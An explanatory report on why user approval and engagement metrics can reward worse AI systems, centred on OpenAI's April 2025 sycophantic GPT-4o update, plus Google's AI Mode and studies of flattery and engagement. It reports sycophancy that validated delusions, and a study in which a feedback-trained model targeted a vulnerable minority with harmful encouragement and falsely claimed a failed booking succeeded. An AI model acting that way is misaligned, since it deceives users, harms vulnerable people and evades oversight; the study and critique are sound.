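Google released AI Mode, a separate search page where people converse with a Gemini model, more gradually. It first used trusted testers and internal evaluations. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes the next step, in March 2025, when the company opened AI Mode in Search Labs, starting with subscribers to a paid plan. The company said its "power users" had been asking for AI answers to more of their searches. People who pay for an AI subscription and then opt into an experiment are probably even less like the public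 than SGE's first volunteers.

During the trial, AI Mode generally showed ordinary web results when its confidence in a reply was low, though Google expected it to answer more questions over time. This caution protected testers but, like Microsoft's cap on Bing conversations, left little evidence about the difficult cases.

Several of the known faults Google listed concern character. AI Mode could take on a persona if a user prompted it to, appear to take sides on a disputed topic, or treat two unlike things as equivalent. It could also follow the slant of a question, so asking why an iguana is a good pet might produce a different answer from asking why it isn't. Someone who has already decided to buy an iguana will probably ask the first question and get the answer they wanted. Google published no rates for any of these faults, although a tester could easily measure the last one by asking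 both versions of many questions.

AI Mode later left Labs and, according to PPC Land, passed one billion monthly users after Google's changes of May 2026. Google had once kept AI Overviews from sounding like a companion, but according to Common Sense Media (2026), one of the May changes put a chat box under every overview that leads straight into a conversation.

Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a risk assessment for children and teenagers, gives both features its lowest rating. In its tests, the features missed clear signs of suicidal thinking, reinforced signs of psychosis and mania, and validated disordered eating. The tests don't show how often this happens in real use. In 2023, Google had designed SGE to show no summary when a query suggested that a person was vulnerable, and to display a hotline when someone searched about self-harm. By 2026, a teenager in distress could describe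 the problem over several messages, which is harder to recognise than a single alarming search.

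## Why did OpenAI's A/B tests approve a sycophantic model in April 2025?

The A/B tests measured whether users liked a new version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained partly to win their approval, and users did like it. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery, and it overruled employees who had talked with the model and thought something was wrong.

Most of what outsiders know comes from two posts by OpenAI and one newspaper investigation. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, 2025, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later it published a fuller account of the training and the checks. In November, the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's posts are closer to the events,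 but the company was explaining its own mistake. The Times account includes details that OpenAI left out, though several rest on what unnamed employees remembered months later.

### Four days in April

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was the default model. OpenAI meant the April update to make GPT-4o's personality feel more intuitive. VentureBeat (2025) reports that when one user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a joke gift, the updated ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. It also reports that when another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, ChatGPT praised their clarity and self-trust.

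| Date in 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases a version of GPT-4o known internally as GG | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts replacing GG with a version known internally as HH | OpenAI for the date, Hill and Valentino-DeVries for the names |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout ends, and chief executive Sam Altman announces better "intelligence and personality" | OpenAI; Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
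| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and, late that night, changes ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery | Hill and Valentino-DeVries; OpenAI |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins restoring the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours | OpenAI |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Altman says free users have the old version back and paid users should follow that day | Fortune |

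The rollout was too fast to serve as a check. OpenAI completed it on Friday but didn't recognise the problem until Sunday, when everybody already had the new version. Pausing at 5% of users over the weekend would have exposed about 25 million people instead of 500 million. This smaller group might not have revealed the fault, because the earlier A/B test had also reached real users without raising an alarm. But Altman's announcement told people that something had changed, and once some of them posted screenshots, others knew what to look for.

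GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was also too sycophantic, though less so than HH. OpenAI described its responses as "more balanced", but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in math, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH lasted about four days, so it can't account for harm that built up over weeks or months.

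Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, argued that people were upset because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". His point has some support, because GG had been the default for about a month without an outcry that forced OpenAI to withdraw it.

### The checks as they stood

OpenAI listed four kinds of checks that an update went through before launch. One was offline evaluations, which scored the model on math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI used these scores to estimate how useful people would find the model. For the April update, the scores, including those for behavior, "generally looked good".

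Some of OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but most of those dealt with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It had some tests for invented facts and deception, but used them mainly to track progress over time. These tests therefore largely left out the harm a model could do to well-meaning users by agreeing with everything. For its most advanced models and for risky new products, OpenAI added red-teaming and tests for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons.

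OpenAI called its hands-on testing sessions "vibe checks" and hoped they would catch faults that automated tests and A/B tests missed. The last check was a small A/B test, in which staff compared users' ratings, choices and usage.

None of the launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI already had a rule against it. The Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, says the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was "concerning" for the company to deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted.

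According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed an evaluation for flattery in 2022, and OpenAI was working on its own when it launched HH. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model copies the user's manner, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

Production traffic could also have provided a warning. In March, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing secrets of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The team that investigated misuse was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching them for signs of psychological distress.

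### How the training changed

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals measure different things, such as correctness, safety or whether users like the answer, and the trained model's behavior depends on how they are weighted.

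The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users' feedback can favor agreeable answers. The update also included memory changes and fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

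For example, a user might ask about a bad business plan, and the model could reply honestly or with flattery.

| Reply | Score from the primary signal | Score from the thumbs signal |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the thumbs signal has weight *t* and the primary signal has the rest, the honest reply scores 0.8(1 − *t*) + 0.4*t* and the flattering one scores 0.5(1 − *t*) + 0.9*t*. The two scores are equal when *t* is 0.375. Training favors the honest reply below that weight and the flattering reply above it.

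The example also shows why changes that looked good separately could cause trouble together. Suppose two changes each add 0.2 to the effective weight of users' approval, starting from zero. With either change alone, the honest reply still scores higher. With both, the weight is 0.4, and the flattering reply scores 0.66 to the honest reply's 0.64. OpenAI has not published its real weights, so outsiders can't tell how close the earlier versions were to the point where flattery scores higher.

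In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) inferred that OpenAI had probably trained a separate model to predict users' ratings and used its predictions as the reward. Such a predictor would be unusual, because reward models normally learn from pairs of answers in which one is better, whereas a thumbs-up applies to a single answer. He thought that the new reward was too easy to maximise, and that reinforcement learning tends to maximise whichever reward is easiest. He also wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up, since people press thumbs-down out of frustration but their reasons for pressing thumbs-up are less clear.

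Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. ChatGPT users do both when they rate its responses. Someone who has just described their own business plan is a poor judge of whether praise for it is accurate, and has more reason to enjoy that praise than a stranger would.

The Times gives a simpler explanation than OpenAI's second post. It reports that staff who examined what went into HH concluded they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This is compatible with OpenAI's version, in which ratings were one of several causes. OpenAI also trained on data other than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different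 answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. The report doesn't specify how much of this data went into HH.

### One signal for training and for testing

OpenAI trained the model on users' ratings and, if The Decoder's account applies to HH, probably on their side-by-side choices too. In the A/B test, OpenAI also used ratings and side-by-side choices to evaluate the model, so it was likely to do well whether it had become more helpful or just more flattering.

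Suppose that a more helpful update would win an A/B test 90% of the time, and that an update that was more flattering but no more helpful would also win 90% of the time. If staff think the two kinds of update are equally likely before the test, they should still think so after a win. A larger sample would only measure users' approval more precisely, and random assignment can't show whether users were rewarding helpfulness or flattery.

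The A/B test was still useful. A model trained on predicted ratings can learn to exploit errors in the predictions and produce answers that score well in training but that people dislike. The test ruled this out by showing that people did approve of HH, and it could also have exposed slow or broken replies. OpenAI's mistake was to treat this approval as evidence that the model behaved well.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 daily or weekly return rates had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Four employees told them that people who got HH were more likely to return daily. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions return rates, although the second says the company measured "usage patterns". Nobody has reported that OpenAI used return rates as a reward in training, so they may have been a somewhat more independent check than the ratings.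 But if people return because a chatbot flatters them, which experiments on flattery make plausible, then flattery raises both ratings and return rates, and one does little to confirm the other.

The Times also reports that OpenAI engineers built many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then gave those to some users in A/B tests, where HH stood out. The tests were therefore used to choose a version as well as to check it. If several candidates are equally helpful but differ in how much they flatter, choosing the one users like best will tend to favor the most flattering. In effect, this adds another round of training for approval, even if no engineer thinks of it that way.

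Another weakness of A/B tests is that they only compare one model with another. HH's test presumably compared it with GG, the default at the time, which Altman later described as too sycophantic. Even a test that counted flattering replies would have measured only how much more HH flattered people than GG did. A developer that approves a series of updates this way, each slightly more sycophantic than the last, could end up with a very sycophantic model without ever seeing a large difference in a test.

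Users in the trial had liked HH, but many users hated it after launch. This may be because OpenAI looked at averages across the trial, while the complaints came from what the Times calls OpenAI's "most vocal users". Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's Model Behavior team, said after the rollback that some people had appreciated the outgoing, emoji-filled personality, particularly for brainstorming and design. HH may well have remained popular with the average user throughout its four days, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI has not published its ratings from that weekend.

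The A/B test may also have been too short, because praise that is pleasant at first can become grating over repeated conversations. In its first post, OpenAI said that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". It didn't disclose how long the test ran.

### What the testers objected to

OpenAI's evaluations and A/B test were favorable before the launch, but according to OpenAI, some of the staff who had talked with the model thought it "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style. OpenAI also wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

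According to the Times, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with extravagant language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The decision looks worse if the testers had named the fault that users noticed days later, because OpenAI could have checked their warning in an afternoon by reading a few hundred of HH's replies to weak ideas. If they had only a vague feeling that something was off, OpenAI would have had to withhold an update with good scores for a reason nobody could state. Both accounts could be true if the official testing instructions left out sycophancy and employees raised it elsewhere. The Times also doesn't date the Slack channel exactly, so some of that discussion may have come after the decision.

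OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the vibe checks. Lambert was more sympathetic. He estimated that OpenAI had something like hundreds of measurements to review before a release, most of them apparently good, and pointed out that researchers learn to trust scores over their gut feelings. Odd-seeming models are also common, and most turn out to be only slightly worse than they should be.

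Some observers suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert rejected this, partly because people who trained models' behavior at several companies had told him that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". The Times report complicates his argument but doesn't refute it, because a company can end up with a flattering model without anyone intending to make one. The people who trained HH may never have thought about retention, while the product team that helped choose between versions was looking at return rates.

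OpenAI had a strong incentive to rely on users' feedback. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that doing so had raised the number of people using ChatGPT each day. A person who worked on the model told them the increase was "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump".

### The promised reforms

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It said it would add an opt-in "alpha" phase "in some cases", so that users could try a model before launch and comment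 on it directly.

The best public evidence that OpenAI followed through is its new testing for sycophancy. It measured sycophancy in GPT-5 before releasing the model in August 2025, including in early A/B tests. Later it made GPT-5 warmer because people had found it too formal, and announced, without giving figures, that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". In April, a similar change of tone had reached everyone without any such test. OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" instead of flattery, but Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* remarked that the company had not explained how praising what users write differs from sycophancy.

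OpenAI later added tests for emotional reliance as well. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers an update of October 3, for which the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards for people in distress. It also compared the new default model with the one from August, using test conversations created to check whether the model encouraged unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Five months earlier, its research on emotional reliance had not been part of the launch process. But OpenAI published the addendum on October 27, more than three weeks after the update, and the results don't show that worse ones would have stopped the launch.

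Newer models seem to behave better. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*, a French report from 2026, describes another evaluation, which OpenAI designed with more than 80 licensed experts and which covers everyday relationship troubles as well as emergencies. OpenAI says its newer models followed the safety rules in 99% of long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for earlier ones. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. The outside results are more persuasive because OpenAI didn't grade them, but we can't tell from them which reforms made the difference or whether OpenAI now makes launch decisions differently.

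It is harder to tell whether the A/B tests have improved. GPT-5's early tests are encouraging, but OpenAI (2026) states in the GPT-5.5 system card that the results come from offline evaluations unless noted otherwise. OpenAI may be running much better A/B tests than it did in April 2025, but outsiders would not learn this from the system card because it mostly leaves out live results.

There seems to be no public record of the alpha phase, though OpenAI had promised one only for some launches and could have run a small one quietly. If a person in an A/B test found HH's praise excessive and pressed thumbs-down, OpenAI could not tell from that whether the answer was too flattering, too long or wrong, but an alpha tester could explain the problem. Outsiders also have no good way to judge whether hands-on testers now have more influence, because they see only the updates OpenAI decides to release.

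OpenAI did announce the warmer GPT-5, even though it called the changes subtle. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who was about to build GPT-5 into a product asked whether the change would also affect the API, and complained that "Great question!" was appearing in responses where it had not appeared before. Changes to API models can matter a great deal to such customers and to researchers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how ChatGPT models respond to users with delusional ideas, reports that the same API endpoint behaved in opposite ways in tests two months apart. An outside test can quickly go out of date when a developer changes a model without saying so. The finding doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, which covered models in ChatGPT.

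In its first post, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Later reports suggest that the pressure for quick gains continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues interpret this as a call to rely more on sources such as one-click feedback, and report that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach. He could be right, because an approval signal is less dangerous when separate tests check for flattery. But those tests are now subject to the same commercial pressure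 that the hands-on testers faced in April.

OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. It withdrew the model on February 13, 2026. OpenAI cited declining use, but The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials had also found the model's potential for harm hard to contain. By then a California judge had ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users.

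On June 12, 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The records could show how much more often people returned to HH than to GG, and what the Model Behavior team wrote before the launch. OpenAI included neither in its two posts.

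## Why can users' approval rise while an assistant gets worse?

Users' approval can rise while an assistant gets worse for them, as happened when a flattering version of GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's A/B tests. Approval is still usually a reasonable guide to quality, because people dislike slow, wrong or confusing answers, and a version that fixes them tends to earn better ratings and more return visits.

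Users' approval can rise while an assistant gets worse for at least four reasons. People choose things in the moment that they would not endorse later. An average can hide a small group that the new version harms. People may use a new version more just because it is new. They also sometimes use a product more because it has failed them.

### Choices that people would not endorse later

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest would rather the host took it away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right. The host can't tell the two cases apart by watching only how fast the bowls empty.

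Their model describes someone looking at posts or videos one after another. It divides the person into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants. It uses four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- *W* is the value of what the person could otherwise do with the time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
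- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

While the reflective self is still interested, each item brings a net value of *v* − *W*. This lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, the person gains nothing but stays for as long as the impulsive self is hooked, which adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average at a cost of *W* each. The expected totals are therefore

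session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self decides not to visit. The table gives invented examples in which *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1.

| Version | *q* | *p* | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More interesting | 0.87 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
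| Somewhat moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

The more interesting version and the very moreish one both raise the session length from 5 items to 7.5. An A/B test that measured session length would score them equally, even though the first makes the user better off by half and the second leaves the user with no net gain from visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if a platform can change only the moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net value of zero. If the platform increases moreishness any further, its most engaged users suddenly quit.

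The model assumes that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. Content that hooks people is often more enjoyable too, and when it is, engagement and net value can rise together for a while before they diverge.

A chatbot user has to write the next message, which leaves more time to think than a feed of videos does. A chatbot that ends every answer with an offer to do more removes part of that effort. Flattery fits the model more loosely, since someone may enjoy hearing that they were right in a quarrel and later wish they had got a frank opinion.

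The model's prediction is probably too optimistic for flattery, though. It assumes that people can estimate how much a visit will be worth to them, which is why they eventually quit. Someone who mistakes flattery for honest advice would overestimate that worth and keep coming back, so the developer would never see the sudden drop in use.

### Experiments on flattering advice

The best experimental evidence that people approve of flattery that harms their judgment comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The study first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and found that they did so 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

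The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behavior or found fault with it. In the other, participants spent eight turns talking with a chatbot about a real conflict from their lives.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
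|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or a neutral style of reply | 804 | 62% higher with flattery | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering AI more and, in the live chat, said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. A developer choosing between the two versions by ratings or stated intention to return would have chosen the one that made people less willing to apologise.

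Many participants described the flattering AI as objective, fair or honest. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but they were just as susceptible to its flattery. A warm style didn't change participants' judgments about the dispute, so removing the gushing tone would probably not fix the problem if the assistant still agreed with users as much.

In the live experiment in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), both chatbots were versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiment had no neutral version, partly because the researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap between the two chatbots' ratings may therefore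 come from people's dislike of a chatbot that condemns them, and an honest but tactful assistant might have been rated closer to the approving one.

The live chats also concerned real disputes in which nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants may have been right, and a chatbot that told them so would have been correct. The imagined dilemmas are better evidence of harm because the forum had judged each writer to be in the wrong, but participants had less at stake in them.

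The experiments show that people can prefer advice that makes them less willing to repair a relationship. None of them followed people over time, so they don't show whether people later regretted that preference or returned to the chatbot more often. The flattering condition seems realistic, since the researchers checked that their chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did.

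### The minority behind an average

Suppose that 1% of an assistant's users hold false beliefs, such as a conviction that their neighbors are spying on them. The current version gently questions these beliefs, and 70% of the group approve of its answers, the same share as among everybody else. A new version validates the beliefs, and the group's approval rises to 95%. If nothing changes for the other 99%, the overall approval rate becomes

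0.99 × 70% + 0.01 × 95% = 70.25%

The harm has raised the score by 0.25 points. Even if everybody else's approval of the new version fell slightly, to 69.9%, the overall score would still rise.

An A/B test would need about half a million ratings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.25 points. A developer with fewer ratings would probably see no change, while one with many more would see a small but statistically reliable improvement. The score would not show where that improvement came from. In a service with 500 million users, that 1% would be 5 million people.

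A model trained on such ratings might also learn to treat the minority differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another model played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the Llama model on these ratings in repeated rounds until the ratings stopped improving.

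In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for simulated users who were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Some users rewarded it for encouraging them to give in, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The descriptions in the main experiment implied that the users it encouraged were gullible, but the result held without that hint.

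In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user's knowledge. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users rated it lower when it admitted the error. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model began talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

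Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed these changes. The therapist model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training improved the models' test scores but removed little of the harm in the therapy setting.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, some of them written to reward bad behavior. Commercial developers also combine ratings with other training signals. The experiment therefore shows that a small group's ratings can be enough to produce this problem, but not how often it happens in practice. It also suggests that a fixed set of test prompts is a poor way to look for such a fault. If a model mistreats 2% of the people it talks to, a random sample of 1,000 real conversations, each with a different person, should contain about 20 examples for a grader to find.

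### The four-week trial of ChatGPT

Averages have caused the same difficulty in research on emotional reliance. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

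The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the study required, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes. People who spent more time with it ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

The trial did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, so this link may not be causal. People might turn to ChatGPT because they are having a lonely month. Jason Phang, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the study, told Platformer that these were "correlations from a preliminary study" (*How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*). Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain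 both changes.

OpenAI also ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed some of the users. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that emotional conversations were rare and that a small group of heavy users accounted for much of the most expressive use. These users were more likely to say they considered ChatGPT a friend. OpenAI's full report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), warns that effects on so few people may not show up in platform-wide figures.

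Searching for emotional conversations could miss some people at risk. In the trial, people assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. A person who asks a chatbot to make every small decision may come to depend on it without ever writing about their feelings.

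The trial also suggests that extra use is not always harmful. The group with the expressive voice used the assistant most, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, but did not end up worse off than the other groups. A developer would have been wrong to reject the voice because it raised use, at least on the evidence of these four weeks.

### Novelty

People often explore a new version of a product out of curiosity. They try the new voice, test the new personality on old questions and show it to friends. This raises the early figures, but the effect fades.

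Suppose curiosity about a new version adds 12% to use in the first week, and this extra use halves every week. Suppose the new version is also slightly less helpful, which permanently lowers use by 2%. Total use would be up 10% in the first week, 4% in the second and 1% in the third, then down 0.5% in the fourth. A one-week A/B test would show a large gain, and a four-week test that reported only its average would still show a gain of 3.6%, even though use was lower than with the old version by the fourth week.

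Approval can also fall when an assistant improves. People who are used to one version may dislike any change at first, so a short test can lead a developer to reject an improvement. This makes it hard to interpret the protests when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025. Some people may have missed the flattery, while others were annoyed that a familiar tool had changed.

Developers can reduce the problem by looking at each week separately, or by testing on new users, for whom both versions are equally new. But weekly figures are noisier than a total, and new users may not behave like people who have used the assistant for a year.

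### Extra use as a sign of failure

A bug in an A/B test on Microsoft's Bing search engine once gave some users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that two of the company's main measures rose as a result, searches per person by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the advertisements looked better next to such bad results.

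They dealt with the puzzle by splitting the number of searches into two parts:

searches per person = searches per visit × visits per person

A better search engine should lower searches per visit, because people find things faster, and raise visits, because they have reason to come back. If a bug causes someone to go from 10 visits a month with 2 searches each to 8 visits with 3 searches each, their searches rise from 20 to 24 even though they have begun to give up on the product. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommended counting visits.

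Message counts for a chatbot have the same weakness. Someone who has to ask four times for working code sends more messages than someone who gets it on the first try. Counting visits would help here too, because most people will eventually abandon a tool that wastes their time. But visit counts would not detect flattery, which made Cheng's participants more willing to return.

Chai Research has published unusually detailed results on the difference between long conversations and return visits. Its app lets people chat with bots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), the chatbot drafted several replies to each message, usually four. A second model scored the drafts, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. The researchers trained this scoring model on past users'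 behavior, without human graders.

The experiment compared three ways of scoring the drafts. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. Each version went to a separate group of new users for 30 days, and another group got unscored replies.

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Users still active on day 30 |
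|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one that produced the longest conversations had the smallest effect on whether people came back. Avoiding replies that users rejected barely lengthened conversations but doubled the gain in return rates. A company that judged its chatbot by conversation length would have chosen the worst version for its long-term business.

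Novelty doesn't seem to explain these gains, because they grew over the 30 days and every group consisted of new users. But Irvine and colleagues treated engagement as the goal and did not measure whether the more popular versions flattered people, encouraged dependence or left them lonelier. The results show that a developer can easily raise return rates by selecting replies for that purpose, but not whether the extra visits benefited users.

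### Votes between anonymous models

Websites that compare models offer another measure of approval. On LMArena, probably the best known of them in 2025, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. Developers can also submit unreleased models, which makes the site a kind of limited release. Voters don't know which company made an answer, so a famous name can't influence them. But they mostly judge a single short exchange, and they have the same reasons as ChatGPT's users to prefer an answer that agrees with them.

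In April 2025 Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of its model Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on LMArena, enough for second place. This version tended to write long, chatty answers full of emojis. Its score was a real measurement of what voters liked, but the public couldn't get it, because Meta had released a different version for download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked around 32nd.

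Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. The site's rules let developers do this and publish only the score they preferred. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena disputed several of the paper's findings and defended testing before release as useful to developers.

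New votes after a launch would gradually remove the part of a score that came from luck, but not the part that came from a style voters enjoy, because new voters would enjoy it too. LMArena has tried to correct for style by adjusting scores for length and formatting. That helps with emojis and bullet points, but it can miss an answer that wrongly tells someone they are right, because such an answer can be short and plain.

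### Many small tests in a row

Selection for users' approval helped produce the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. The same selection can happen more slowly when a developer A/B tests every update and keeps only those that raise return rates. Each decision has little effect, but over time, as in natural selection, the assistant accumulates whatever traits bring people back.

An assistant can bring users back by being more helpful, but that is hard. It may also keep them by agreeing with them, ending each answer with an unnecessary question, or hiding its uncertainty so that they don't try a competitor. It might encourage them to treat it as a friend, or recommend its maker's paid plan when a rival offers the same feature for free. An A/B test that counts returning users can't distinguish these tactics from real help.

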